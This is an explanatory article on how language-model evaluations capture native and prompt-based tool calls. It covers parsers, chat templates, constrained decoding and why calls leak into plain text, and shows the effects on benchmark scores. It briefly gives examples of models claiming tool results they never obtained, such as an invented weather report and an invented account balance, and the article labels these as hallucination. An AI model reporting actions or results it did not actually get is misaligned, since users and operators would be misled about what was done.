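# Native and Prompt-Based Tool Calling in Model Evaluations

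## What is a native tool call, and what is an emulated one?

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a language model use external software. A language model only produces text, so on its own it cannot look up today's weather, query a database or change a file. But it can write a request to run a named function with particular arguments. Another program reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the guide to a widely used library for running open models, stresses that the model requests the call and the developer has to carry it out.

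To measure how well models use tools, researchers use a harness, a program that sends the model each task, runs the tools, returns the results and records the scores. The harness can obtain the model's tool calls in two ways. In native mode, the evaluator sends the tool definitions through a dedicated part of the provider's API (the interface programs use to send requests to a hosted model), and the calls come back in a dedicated part of the response, the tool field. OpenAI's format, which many other providers have copied, names this field `tool_calls`. In prompted, or "emulated", mode, the evaluator describes the tools in the ordinary prompt and asks for calls in a certain written format, and the harness searches the reply for that format. The same model can earn different scores in the two modes, and the harness may treat a call as missing if it appears in a part of the response that the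 harness doesn't check.

Prompted calls came first. The ReAct paper of 2022 established a pattern in which the model writes out its reasoning and then an action, and a program performs the action and adds the result to the prompt as text. Other researchers trained models specifically to use tools. Gorilla, for instance, learned to use 1,645 programming interfaces, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In June 2023 OpenAI began to accept function descriptions alongside the prompt and to return structured data naming the function to run. The programmer Willison called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern" in *OpenAI*, a blog post on the release. Other providers built similar interfaces, but prompted calls remained in use. Google's Gemma 3, an open model released in March 2025, supports function calling "exclusively through prompt engineering",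 as Willison (2025) observed in *Function calling with Gemma*. Its successor, Gemma 4, has its own call format, which makes the two models convenient for comparing native and prompted calls.

### One request in native mode

Google has published a complete run of Gemma 4 handling a user's question about the weather in Tokyo, including the text that a hosted service would normally hide.

The developer begins with a function, `get_current_weather`, and a description of it in JSON Schema. JSON is a notation for data as named values, and JSON Schema is a standard way to state what a piece of JSON may contain. A minimal description looks like this:

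```json
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Current weather in a city",
  "parameters": {
    "required": ["location"],
    "properties": {
      "unit": {"enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"], "type": "string"},
      "location": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "type": "object"
  }
}
```

The call must include a location and may include a unit, which must be one of the two listed. Hugging Face's library can generate such a schema from a Python function, using the function's name, argument types and documentation comment but not the code inside. The model therefore receives only the schema's description of the tool, which can be incomplete. Google warns that automatic conversion may describe a complicated argument, such as a settings object with a theme and a font size, only as an "object", without listing its fields.

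A model reads messages and schemas as one long string of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the chat template is the rule that produces the string. Gemma 4's template opens a system turn, writes the developer's general instructions, adds the tool declaration between two special markers, writes the user's question in a separate turn, and opens the model's turn. It also rewrites the schema in a notation specific to Gemma 4, which removes the quotation marks from field names, puts type names in capitals, and replaces the ordinary quotation marks around text with a special token. Hosted services do something similar. *Function calling*, OpenAI's developer guide, states that function definitions enter the system message "in a syntax the model has been trained on", so they take up room in the model's context and customers pay for them as input.

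Gemma 4 then continues the string one token at a time. In Google's run, it generated a marker that opens the call, the function's name, the location "Tokyo, JP", a marker that closes the call, and a marker where the tool's result should begin, then stopped. The "JP" follows an example in the function's documentation comment. The model left out the unit, for which the function has a default. At this point, the call is still only text, and no program has contacted a weather service.

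The tool parser turns that line into something a program can act on. In Google's demonstration, the parser is a short function built on regular expressions, which are patterns for finding pieces of text. In a deployed system, it is usually part of the serving software, the program that hosts the model behind an API. *Tool Calling*, the documentation for the popular open-source server vLLM, lists more than twenty model families with their parsers, and whoever starts the server selects one by name. Hermes models write JSON between a pair of tags, while some Llama models write a Python list of function calls. According to vLLM's documentation, Gemma 4's format is not JSON, so its parser has to translate the call as well as extract it. Even neighbouring versions of one model can need different parsers, as GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 do.

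The server now assembles a response with empty text and a tool field that holds an identifier for the call, the function's name and the arguments. OpenAI's format encodes the arguments as a JSON string inside the larger JSON response. The `finish_reason` field records why generation ended, with `tool_calls` meaning that the model requested a tool and `stop` meaning that it finished its answer.

The harness reads the tool field, checks that the function exists and runs it. Google's demonstration function always returns 15 degrees and sunny. The harness appends this result to the conversation, and the chat template renders the whole conversation into one string again, with the result after the call. Gemma 4 then writes that Tokyo is sunny at 15 degrees Celsius. In a longer task, the cycle repeats until a reply arrives without a call, because a typical harness treats an empty tool field as the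 end of the task.

### The same request in prompted mode

Gemma 3 generates no special markers for tools. A program has to detect a call by checking whether the output matches the format that the prompt asked for, as Google's *Gemma を使用した関数呼び出し*, the Japanese edition of the company's Gemma 3 guide, explains. Google recommends a prompt that announces the available functions, prescribes a format for calls, forbids any other text in a reply that contains one, and then lists the schemas. One version of the prompt asks for Python-style calls and another for JSON. Google's example looks up a product by its number. With the weather function in its place, and the tool list in the system prompt, the reply to the Tokyo question should be:

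```json
{"name": "get_current_weather", "parameters": {"location": "Tokyo"}}
```

The API treats this as an ordinary answer. The JSON is in the text of the reply, the tool field is empty and `finish_reason` is `stop`. The harness uses an extractor, a piece of code that finds the JSON object, decodes it and compares the name with the list of tools. The harness then runs the function and pastes the result into the next message.

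Schmid (2025), in *Google Gemma 3 Function Calling Example*, ran a complete loop of this kind with a currency converter. His prompt told the model to put any call in a code block labeled `tool_code`. When he asked for $200,000 in euros, Gemma 3 wrote a sentence about what it would do, followed by the block. A regular expression found the block, Python executed the line inside, and the program sent back the result, 180000.0, in a second block formatted as a user message. The model then answered €180,000.

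The opening sentence didn't interfere with extraction here because Schmid's pattern searches for the block anywhere in the reply. An extractor that tried to decode the whole reply as JSON would reject a call with a sentence in front of it, even if the model had chosen the right function and arguments. Prompted mode therefore depends on the quality of the evaluator's extractor, much as native mode depends on the provider's parser. It also depends on the model following the instructions. Google cautions that Gemma models, especially the smaller ones, may ignore instructions that are too detailed or badly worded.

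Evaluators have practical reasons to accept these risks. The model may have no call format of its own, or the provider may not have set up a parser for it. Some APIs also limit the number of tools. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *MCPVerse*, a benchmark with 552 tools, when the GPT-4o API accepted 128 and the Gemini 2.5 Pro API accepted 512. They used prompted calls to test both models on toolsets that exceeded their limits.

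### Four replies to one question

An evaluator who sends the Tokyo question in native mode may receive any of the replies below. The table describes the model's special markers in words.

| Reply | Text | Tool field | `finish_reason` | What a harness that reads only the tool field does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call in the tool field | Empty | `get_current_weather`, location Tokyo | `tool_calls` | Runs the function and returns the result to the model |
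| The model's own markers left in the text | An opening marker, the function's name, the location Tokyo, a closing marker | Empty | `stop` | Records the markup as the final answer |
| Bare JSON in the text | `{"name": "get_current_weather", "parameters": {"location": "Tokyo"}}` | Empty | `stop` | Records the JSON as the final answer |
| Prose claim | "I checked the weather service. It is 18 degrees and clear in Tokyo." | Empty | `stop` | Records the sentence as the final answer, though no tool ran |

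The function runs only when the call is in the tool field. The harness cannot distinguish the other replies because each contains some text, no call, and a signal that the model has finished. *Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is* (Wilson, 2026) describes the result in a voice product built on LiveKit, a framework for voice agents. LiveKit passes the leftover markup to the speech synthesiser, and the agent reads it aloud to the customer.

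An agent's run on a long task can end early if a raw tool call appears in the model's text. In the forum post *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer described this happening with an open model from OpenAI. The model handled questions that needed a couple of tool calls. On questions that needed about five or more, the earlier calls went through normally, but at some point a raw call would appear in the text and the agent software would accept it as the final answer. This is one user's account, and the developer had not found the cause after weeks of trying, but it suggests that later calls can fail even when the first one succeeds.

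LiveKit's software deliberately does not search the text for calls. Wilson argues that code to recognise every model family's syntax would be fragile and would interfere with streaming, which delivers a reply piece by piece as the model generates it. That is a sensible choice for a product, but in an evaluation it groups together quite different behaviours. The leftover markup and the bare JSON both name the right function and the right city, and a more tolerant harness could recover either. The prose claim contains no call to recover. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a benchmark of when models should call tools, classifies a direct answer to a question that requires a tool as a hallucination, or invented answer. That seems the right description of the 18 degrees in the table.

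Whether a call runs also depends on the harness. Bare JSON in the reply text is a misplaced call in native mode but a valid one in prompted mode, and a harness that only extracts JSON from text would run it. The same harness would miss Gemma 4's markup, which is not JSON, and the call that was correctly placed in the tool field, because the text of that reply is empty.

### What the word "native" bundles together

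The same tokens can end up as a call in the tool field or as a call left in the text. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*, a page for users of its Dynamo serving software, explains how to inspect those tokens. A developer can ask the server to return log probabilities, a record of each generated token, along with the normal response. In NVIDIA's example, a question about the weather in New York, the tool field contains a clean call to a weather function and the text is empty. The token record in the same response begins with a tag that opens a tool call, followed by a line break and the first characters of some JSON. Joining the recorded tokens gives the model's output before parsing.

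Every tool call begins as generated text, and "native" refers to three separate things: the format the model learned in training, the party that parses the output, and the place where the call arrives. A well-configured commercial API combines all three, but each can occur without the others. In Google's demonstration, Gemma 4 writes calls in its trained format, but the developer's own code parses them and no API is involved. vLLM can force any model it supports to produce a call, so a call in the tool field may come from a model that never learned a format for one. Ross and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves but fitted the tool descriptions and calls to the syntax each model prefers. For models that specify none, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they used a short generic prompt and JSON.

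A model can depend heavily on the format it was trained to use. OpenAI warns that its gpt-oss models "will not work correctly" without harmony, the format in which they learned to hold conversations and call functions. Wilson says GPT models are reliable across different services because they produce OpenAI's API format directly, so nothing needs translating. The gpt-oss models fit this explanation poorly because, as Wilson acknowledges, they write harmony and need a parser like any other open model. It is at least as likely that OpenAI's hosted service translates the output where customers cannot see it.

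An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the scores alone why a model's native and prompted results differ. The model may be worse at an unfamiliar format, one parser may accept more formatting errors than the other, or the harness may be checking the wrong part of the response for tool calls.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding can prevent some of these failures during generation. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. Constrained decoding rules out every token that would break a given schema or grammar. With the weather function, once the model has written the field name `unit` and an opening quotation mark, it can only continue with tokens that spell out "celsius" or "fahrenheit". To do this, vLLM first compiles the schema into a finite-state machine that specifies which continuations are allowed at each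 point. Compilation adds several seconds to the first request, and later requests reuse the finite-state machine.

OpenAI introduced its version, Structured Outputs, in 2024. A developer turns it on for a function by setting `strict` to true. The schema must then forbid extra fields and mark every field as required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to allow its value to be null.

Whether the constraint is active depends on the settings. The `tool_choice` setting can name a specific function, require at least one call or, with the value `auto`, let the model decide whether to call a tool. vLLM enforces the schema in the named and required cases. Under `auto`, it does so only if at least one tool has the strict setting and the parser supports it. Otherwise the model writes freely and the parser extracts what it can. If the developer does not specify the strict setting, OpenAI's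 newer Responses API tries to convert the schema to strict form, while its older Chat Completions API leaves the schema unenforced. Two evaluators could therefore both report native mode for the same model when only one had the constraint switched on.

The constraint prevents one class of error. Llama models sometimes write a list of values as a single string, according to vLLM's list of their known issues, and a schema can rule this out. But the constraint guarantees only the form of the call. According to its documentation, vLLM guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, a call requesting the weather in Kyoto still satisfies the schema. So does a call to the weather function in reply to a question about train times.

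Enforcement can itself produce odd output. OpenAI describes models that drift into very long or repetitive text under a custom grammar, text that is syntactically valid but semantically wrong, and recommends a tighter grammar and a clearer prompt. vLLM similarly advises developers to state the expected format in the prompt, so that the model already tends to write what the software forces it to write. Requiring a call is a more direct problem in an evaluation, because the model cannot respond correctly to a test item that should be answered without a tool.

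## Why do tool calls sometimes come back as plain text?

A tool call leaks when the model writes it but it stays in the reply text instead of reaching the tool field. Most known causes are in the serving software, which has to build the right prompt, separate the model's reasoning from its answer, and recognise and translate the call. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the evaluator with an empty tool field. Developers fix these faults quickly, so a fault in one version of a server may be gone a month later, but new models bring new ones.

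### A missing or mismatched parser

The simplest cause is a server with no parser for the model's tool-call format. In the November 2026 source code of vLLM, a server without a tool parser returns the model's whole output as text, with no tool calls. Wilson reports that Gemma fails behind one provider's API for this reason, while the same model works behind another's.

vLLM usually catches this case early. If a request offers tools and lets the model decide whether to use them, a server started without the tool-calling settings rejects the request with an error, according to *Gotcha*, a troubleshooting note that covers vLLM 0.19.0. An evaluator will notice that error. A wrong parser is harder to spot because the server starts normally and answers every request.

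The list of formats in NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* suggests that it is easy to choose the wrong parser. Qwen3-Instruct writes JSON inside a pair of tags. Qwen3-Coder uses the same opening tag but follows it with XML, which wraps each value in named tags, so it needs a different parser. DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 use similar markup but different names for the outer tag, so a search for V3.2's tag name finds nothing in V4's output.

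This is still a cause, although new models now tend to come with parsers. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for Kimi K3, including tool calling, on July 27 as part of the model's launch. The operator still has to select the parser, though. vLLM's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a setup guide for another recent Kimi model, does this in the start command.

Providers also differ in how they report a failed call. In the forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, an employee of the hosting company Groq explained that the company now tries harder to detect failed calls when it parses the model's output. The user then gets an error and can resend the request. A harness that retries after errors would resend the request to Groq, but would accept leaked text from another provider as the final answer.

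### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

A correct parser doesn't help if the prompt is wrong. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tracked down such faults when running Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The engineer used vLLM 0.11.0, from late 2025, to run the 4,000 requests in K2-Vendor-Verifier, Moonshot's test for companies that host its models.

| Test run | Calls attempted | Valid calls | Calls that failed validation |
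|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own API | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM before the fixes | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

vLLM initially returned about 17% as many valid tool calls as Moonshot's API. It returned 3,705 replies as ordinary finished answers, compared with 2,679 from Moonshot's API.

The largest fault was in the chat template. A template normally ends the prompt by opening the assistant's turn, so that the model replies. Kimi K2's template did this only when the server passed it the option `add_generation_prompt`. The template function accepted that option through a catch-all for extra settings and did not list it by name. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the options that a function lists, so it dropped this one without warning. The prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model carried on the conversation as plain text.

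The engineer found this by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished string to a lower-level endpoint that applies no template, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then updated the model's published files to list the option by name, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM so that it would pass standard template options even when they are not listed. These failures were not strictly leaked calls, since the model had not written a proper reply at all, but a harness can't distinguish them from leaks.

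Another fault appeared only in conversations that already contained tool calls. A message that contains a tool call often has no other content, so its text field is an empty string. vLLM converted this string into a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi K2's template could handle only a string, so it printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt just before the earlier call. Moonshot changed the template to check whether it had received a string or a list.

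The last fault was in vLLM's parser. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, which contains the function's name and a running number. If the conversation included calls from another system, with identifiers like `search:0`, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`. The parser used the full stop to find the function's name. Without one, it hit an error and discarded the call, even if the function and arguments were right.

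Moonshot's own API avoids this problem by rewriting the identifiers in the conversation before passing it to the model, and Moonshot recommends that other hosts do the same. The engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser. The two template fixes had already made bad identifiers less common, because the model is more likely to produce a well-formed call when the prompt is formatted correctly.

After the fixes, valid calls rose more than fourfold. (The post's text lists 971 valid calls and 316 errors, which differs slightly from its table, without explanation.) The model also mostly called tools at the right times. About 82% of its calls came where the test expected one, and it made about 85% of the expected calls.

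However, the share of attempted calls that failed validation rose from 12% to 24%. The engineer traced these errors to calls for tools that were not in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. The parser found these calls, so they were not leaks. Moonshot's API blocks them with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to allow only the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

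The template faults remain only in copies of Kimi K2 downloaded before Moonshot's updates. The missing Enforcer is also less of a problem now that vLLM and other servers have adopted "structural tags". MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), an announcement from an open-source project for running models, explains that these tags let a model write freely until it begins a call, then restrict it to its own call format and the available tools. In MLC's tests on four models, every call matched its schema, and the smaller models gained the most in accuracy.

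### Malformed and unfinished calls

The identifier `search:2` is an example of a model drifting from its trained format. OpenAI's gpt-oss models can drift too. If their output ends where the harmony format does not allow it to, vLLM logs a warning and returns the raw text it has recovered as the final answer, according to its source code in November 2026. This could explain why the gpt-oss agent described earlier ended its task with a raw call.

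A call can also be cut off when the model reaches its output limit. vLLM's older parsers return the unfinished markup as text, which may look like a leak. Its newer parsers remove the markup, so the same call may look like an empty answer.

### Calls inside the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the server moves that reasoning into a separate field. vLLM does this first and passes only the remainder to the tool parser. If the model writes a tool call inside its reasoning, the call stays unparsed in the reasoning field, and a harness that checks only the text and tool fields will miss it.

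A correctly placed call can also come back as plain text if the server wrongly identifies where the reasoning ends. The server often puts the opening reasoning marker in the prompt, so the model's output starts partway through the reasoning without that marker. vLLM's parser for Kimi K3 has to handle this case. Each of Kimi K3's markers is also three tokens long, whereas Kimi K2 used a single token to open its reasoning.

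Wilson advises voice agent developers to turn reasoning off, partly because it is slow. An evaluator who did so would avoid the fault but test the model in a different condition.

In mid-2026, NVIDIA's Dynamo 1.2.0 put many of Kimi K2.6's tool calls and some of its final answers in the reasoning field. NVIDIA had fixed this in its development version by June 2026.

### Markers split by streaming

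When a server streams a reply, the marker that opens a tool call can be split between two chunks of text. If the server sends the first half to the user as ordinary text before the second half arrives, the user sees a fragment of markup, and the parser may miss the call because the second half alone doesn't match the marker.

vLLM's November 2026 code prevents this by holding back any text that might be the start of a marker. If the next piece completes the marker, the parser processes it. If not, the server releases the text as part of the answer. Sometimes the code has to wait even when it has a complete marker, because a longer marker begins with the same characters.

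Kimi K3 needs further precautions because its markers consist of several tokens. When vLLM turns tokens back into text, it can put spaces between these special tokens, which would make the parser's search patterns fail. The Kimi K3 parser turns this spacing off and, as a backup, accepts spaces inside the markers. It releases a call only after the call's closing marker arrives.

One weakness remained in the August 2026 version. Kimi K3 doesn't escape markers inside text arguments, so if the model edits a file that contains Kimi K3's closing marker, the parser treats that marker as the end of the argument. This will be rare in most evaluations, but a coding task about chat templates could trigger it.

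### Forced calls in the wrong format

Constrained decoding is meant to prevent formatting errors, but it can also cause tool calls to come back as plain text. If a request requires the model to use a tool, vLLM's general method forces the model to write the call as JSON. Kimi K2 learned to write calls between its own special markers, with an identifier before the arguments. Its parser searches for that format, so it can miss the JSON call.

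*fix* (alexeldeib, 2026), a repair to vLLM proposed in May 2026, includes six failed replies from a hosted copy of Kimi K2.6, three of which involved forced calls. In two of those three, the user asked about the weather in Boston but the request forced a calculator function, which tests whether the server applies the setting. The replies were `{ "expression": "5" }` and `{ "expression": "2 + 2"}`, returned as text with a `finish_reason` of `stop`. These are valid arguments for the calculator, but the function's name is missing, so a harness could recover the call only if it had recorded which function it forced.

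In the third case, the request required a tool without naming one. The server returned a calculator call but no reasoning, although the request enabled reasoning. The JSON constraint probably applied from the first token, so the model could not reason before making the call. Forcing calls could therefore lower a reasoning model's score even when every call arrives in the right field.

In the other three failures, the request prohibited tools, but the server returned calls anyway. The developer first listed all six failures as fixed, then explained, when a reviewer questioned this, that a separate private patch had fixed those three. The evidence for the proposal itself is the three forced calls, which all appeared in the tool field after the change, in responses that included reasoning.

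The proposal replaces the JSON constraint with a structural tag for Kimi's own markers. The reviewer noticed that an early version did not allow a space before one of the markers. Kimi K2.6 often writes spaces there, as the developer's saved replies confirmed. A constraint can use the right markers and still push a model away from what it learned in training. The developer agreed to allow the spaces.

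The proposal was still open in early June 2026, but newer software handles forced calls better. By August, vLLM's parser for Kimi K3 used the model's own format instead of the general JSON method. As of November 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*, Dynamo turns structural tags on by default. Its main request-processing code keeps them for forced Kimi K2 calls even when the operator switches off the optional ones.

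Support is still uneven. NVIDIA's list of tested parsers covers Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen but not Gemma 4, gpt-oss or MiniMax, which fall back on ordinary parsing. Dynamo can also run on TensorRT-LLM, another NVIDIA engine, which ignores structural tags by default.

### NVIDIA's test of seven models

NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (June 5, 2026) gives an idea of how often the serving software is the cause. It reports the results of a fixed set of test requests, or probes, for seven open models, with 36 to 48 probes per model. NVIDIA sent probes in both streaming and non-streaming form, so a single fault could count twice.

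NVIDIA divided the failures into two groups. "Dynamo errors" are parser faults, other breaches of the API format, and timeouts. "Other errors" are mostly caused by the model's behaviour, but they include cases that NVIDIA had not yet attributed to either Dynamo or the model.

| Model | Dynamo 1.2.0: failures | Dynamo / other errors | Development version: failures | Dynamo / other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
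| Kimi K2.6 | 22 of 36 | 21 / 1 | 2 of 36 | 0 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 46 | 0 / 0 | 0 of 46 | 0 / 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 of 48 | 4 / 0 | 3 of 48 | 3 / 0 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 8 of 46 | 2 / 6 | 4 of 46 | 2 / 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 48 | 2 / 0 | 2 of 46 | 2 / 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 of 48 | 1 / 0 | 0 of 46 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14 of 48 | 2 / 12 | 14 of 48 | 2 / 12 |

Kimi K2.6 failed for very different reasons than GPT-OSS 120B. Of its 22 failures in version 1.2.0, 18 were parser or API faults and three were timeouts. After NVIDIA's fixes, only one task still failed, in both streaming and non-streaming form. The task was to run a search and then crawl web pages, but the model asked for clarification instead of calling a tool. NVIDIA saw no leaked markers in this version.

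GPT-OSS 120B failed 14 probes in both versions, also with no leaked markers, so a better search for leaked markup would not have recovered any of them. When a prompt needed several tools, or several calls at once, the model returned only one call. It answered a simple calculation in text instead of using the provided tool, and its final answer in the search task lacked the expected evidence.

Changing the software version reversed the order of the two models. On Dynamo 1.2.0, Kimi K2.6 failed 61% of its probes and GPT-OSS 120B failed 29%. On the development version, Kimi K2.6 failed 6% and GPT-OSS 120B still failed 29%. The numbers are small and the probes are not a benchmark, but an evaluator comparing the two models on version 1.2.0 would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

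Across all seven models, Dynamo errors fell from 32 to 9. Most of the remaining 9 came from probes that put marker-like text inside an argument, the same kind of problem vLLM acknowledges for Kimi K3. With Gemma 4, the call reached the tool field, but the parser cut off a database query just before the marker-like text. A harness that only checks whether a call arrived would count that reply as a success.

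### Model fault or parser fault?

An API response shows what the server returned, which may differ from what the model wrote. A response with ordinary text, an empty tool field and a `finish_reason` of `stop` can have several causes. The model may have decided that it didn't need a tool. The server may have left off the end of the prompt, as vLLM did with Kimi K2. The model may also have written a call inside its reasoning, and some servers return the reasoning only if the user asks for it.

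Leaked markup is more informative, because it shows that the model tried to make a call. If the tag is well formed, it also shows that the failure came after the model had written the call. Wilson takes such a tag as proof that the request was fine and that the model chose the right tool with valid arguments, but a well-formed call can still be a poor choice. When the markup is slightly wrong, the failure may have more than one cause. In the `search:2` case, an inconsistent conversation history led the model to break its own format, and a strict parser then discarded the call.

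When a request forces a tool call, the server may return neither a call nor text. This happens in the general JSON method that vLLM still had in November 2026 if the model's reply should contain a list of calls but can't be read as one. If the request names a function and the reply isn't streamed, the server instead labels whatever text the model wrote as that function's arguments, so the tool field contains a call even if the text makes no sense as one.

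An API's safeguards can also hide a model's mistakes. Moonshot's API corrected identifiers and blocked tools that the request did not offer, so both the model and these safeguards contributed to its record of no invalid calls. On vLLM, without these safeguards, the same model family produced more than 300 invalid calls.

Even engineers with access to the full requests and responses can find it hard to tell whether the model or the parser caused a failure. NVIDIA classifies an argument that loses its marker-like text as a likely parser fault, but for GPT-OSS 120B it notes only that the argument "omits the requested marker-like text". The parser may have removed the text, or the model may never have written it, and only the raw output could show which happened.

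## How does a call in the wrong place change a score?

A harness needs a rule for deciding whether a reply contains a tool call. Under strict scoring, it counts only calls that arrive in the tool field or in one prescribed format. Under tolerant scoring, it counts anything it can parse as a call using any of several rules. For the Tokyo weather question, only a tolerant harness could count the leftover markup or the bare JSON.

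Strict scoring treats a leaked call as no call, which usually makes a model look less capable than it is. Tolerant scoring can credit a call that no deployed system would have run, which makes the model look more capable than it is. These effects reverse on no-call items, where the model should not call any tool. On these items, a leaked call earns a point under strict scoring, and the model loses a point under tolerant scoring if the parser mistakes an ordinary sentence for a call.

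### Small losses compound over long tasks

A leaked call makes the model get one item wrong in a test of single questions, but in a task with several steps it can end the attempt early, so the model fails the whole task.

Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, the steps are independent, and the task requires all of them. The model finishes a six-step task with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. If 5% of its calls also go in the wrong place, and each misplaced call ends the task, the chance of completing a step falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The chance of finishing the task falls to 0.855⁶, or 39%.

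| Steps in the task | Finished, no leaks | Finished, 5% of calls leak | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85.5% | 5% |
| 6 | 53% | 39% | 26% |
| 10 | 35% | 21% | 40% |
| 18 | 15% | 6% | 60% |

A loss of this size can change a ranking. A second model that gets only 86% of steps right, but whose calls never leak, finishes the six-step task 40% of the time, just ahead of the better model.

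Real leaks are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in a few tasks, such as those with marker-like text in an argument, fewer tasks fail at the same average leak rate than the table shows. Long tasks fail more often if leaks become more common as a conversation grows.

The harness's response to a leak also matters. If it resent the request, and the second attempt had the same independent 5% chance of leaking, only 0.25% of steps would fail for this reason and the six-step figure would recover to 52%. Resending doesn't help when the fault repeats every time, as it does with a parser for the wrong format.

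### A model that scored zero

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models on 24 tasks, such as rebooking a disrupted train journey or matching invoices against purchase orders. All the models used the same agent software and ran on Ollama, a program for serving models on one's own hardware. Each model made 72 attempts, or episodes. Of these, 24 were under ordinary conditions, and the rest had a correction partway through or an unclear reply from a tool. The researchers decided in advance that the first reply with text but no tool call would end an episode as incomplete, and that the harness would send no reminder.

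Nemotron 3 Nano 4B (L14) reached no goals. Sixty-four of its 72 episodes ended with a text reply. In 60 of these, the reply was a tool call in XML-like markup that this version of Ollama did not parse. In the other four, it was a JSON object of arguments with no function name.

Ollama parsed the calls in 202 of L14's 277 replies normally, so an evaluator who sent a single test request would probably have seen nothing wrong. But 64 replies (23%) ended the episode, and the benchmark's reference solutions take between 10 and 18 tool calls. At that rate, a model that always chose the right call and made one call per reply would get through 10 calls about 7% of the time, and through 18 calls less than 1% of the time. L14's score of zero is therefore very weak evidence of how well it chooses tools.

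Zhu and colleagues conclude that these failures mostly measure how well the model's call format fits the parser. That is a fair reading of the score, but the parser may not be the only cause. The unparsed calls often stopped after the function's name or a single parameter. A more tolerant parser could have identified the tool L14 was calling, but it could not have supplied missing arguments, so some of these episodes would probably have failed on any server.

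Three other models also ended many episodes with text replies, for different reasons.

| Model | Episodes ending in a text reply | Unparsed XML-like call | Bare JSON | Other text | Goals reached under ordinary conditions (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L14, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 64 | 60 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| L05, North Mini Code 1.0 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| L15, LFM2.5 8B-A1B | 29 | 3 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
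| L04, LFM2.5 24B-A2B | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

L14 and L05 look alike in a log that records only why each episode ended, but L05's final replies contained no calls in any format, so no parser could have recovered one. Some of the "other text" was final summaries. The benchmark requires a model to end its work by calling a `finish` tool, and a model that writes its summary as ordinary text instead fails the task even if it has left everything in the correct state. Strict scoring lowers the score here too, but because the model did not follow an instruction.

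### What a tolerant parser accepts

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, chose tolerant parsing. Their benchmark takes 199 tool-calling questions from five older benchmarks and adds altered versions with typos, confusingly similar tools or simulated tool errors. The parser tries a series of formats, in an order that depends on the source benchmark, until one of them yields a call. Here is how the Tokyo call might look in some of the accepted formats:

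| Accepted format | Example |
|---|---|
| Python-style call in brackets | `[get_current_weather(location="Tokyo")]` |
| The same with a colon | `[get_current_weather(location:"Tokyo")]` |
| ReAct | `Action: get_current_weather`, then `Action Input: {"location": "Tokyo"}` on the next line |
| Function name before JSON | `get_current_weather: {"location": "Tokyo"}` |
| Web-style query | `get_current_weather?location=Tokyo` |
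| JSON object | `{"tool": "get_current_weather", "args": {"location": "Tokyo"}}` |

The parser also accepts JSON inside several kinds of tags. In a plain JSON object, the function's name can appear under any of six field names and the arguments under any of five. For questions from one source benchmark, the parser also accepts a bare Python call.

Only the parsing is tolerant. After the parser finds a call, the scorer compares its name and arguments with the known answer, under rules that vary somewhat between the source benchmarks. Tolerant parsing suits this benchmark because its sources use different call formats and its models were trained on different ones, so a single strict format would have favoured the models trained on it. Of the 20 models that the researchers served themselves, 11 received the tools in the prompt and nine used native calls, and all 20 appear in the same ranking.

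However, this tolerance doesn't extend equally to all models. Several of the accepted formats were included because a particular model used them. The web-style query came from Llama 3.2, and the colon came from a small model trained from Qwen2.5. Zhou and colleagues could extend the parser and rescore saved replies without running the models again. If a new model uses a format that isn't on the list, the scorer records its calls as missing.

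Some of the credited calls would also fail in a product. A server that expects JSON between tags would return `get_current_weather?location=Tokyo` to the user as text. The benchmark never has to execute the call, so this problem does not appear in the score.

One of the benchmark's published examples shows a different problem. A user asks for an account balance, and a 3-billion-parameter model writes a correct call to the balance tool, then adds in the same reply, "Your current account balance is $1000," although no tool had returned a balance. The parser extracts the call, the scorer compares it with the expected one, and the model gets full credit. Full credit is right for the call, but an application that displayed the whole reply would show the customer an invented figure. A rule against any text beside a call would catch this reply, but it would also reject the harmless opening sentence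 that Gemma 3 wrote before its currency conversion.

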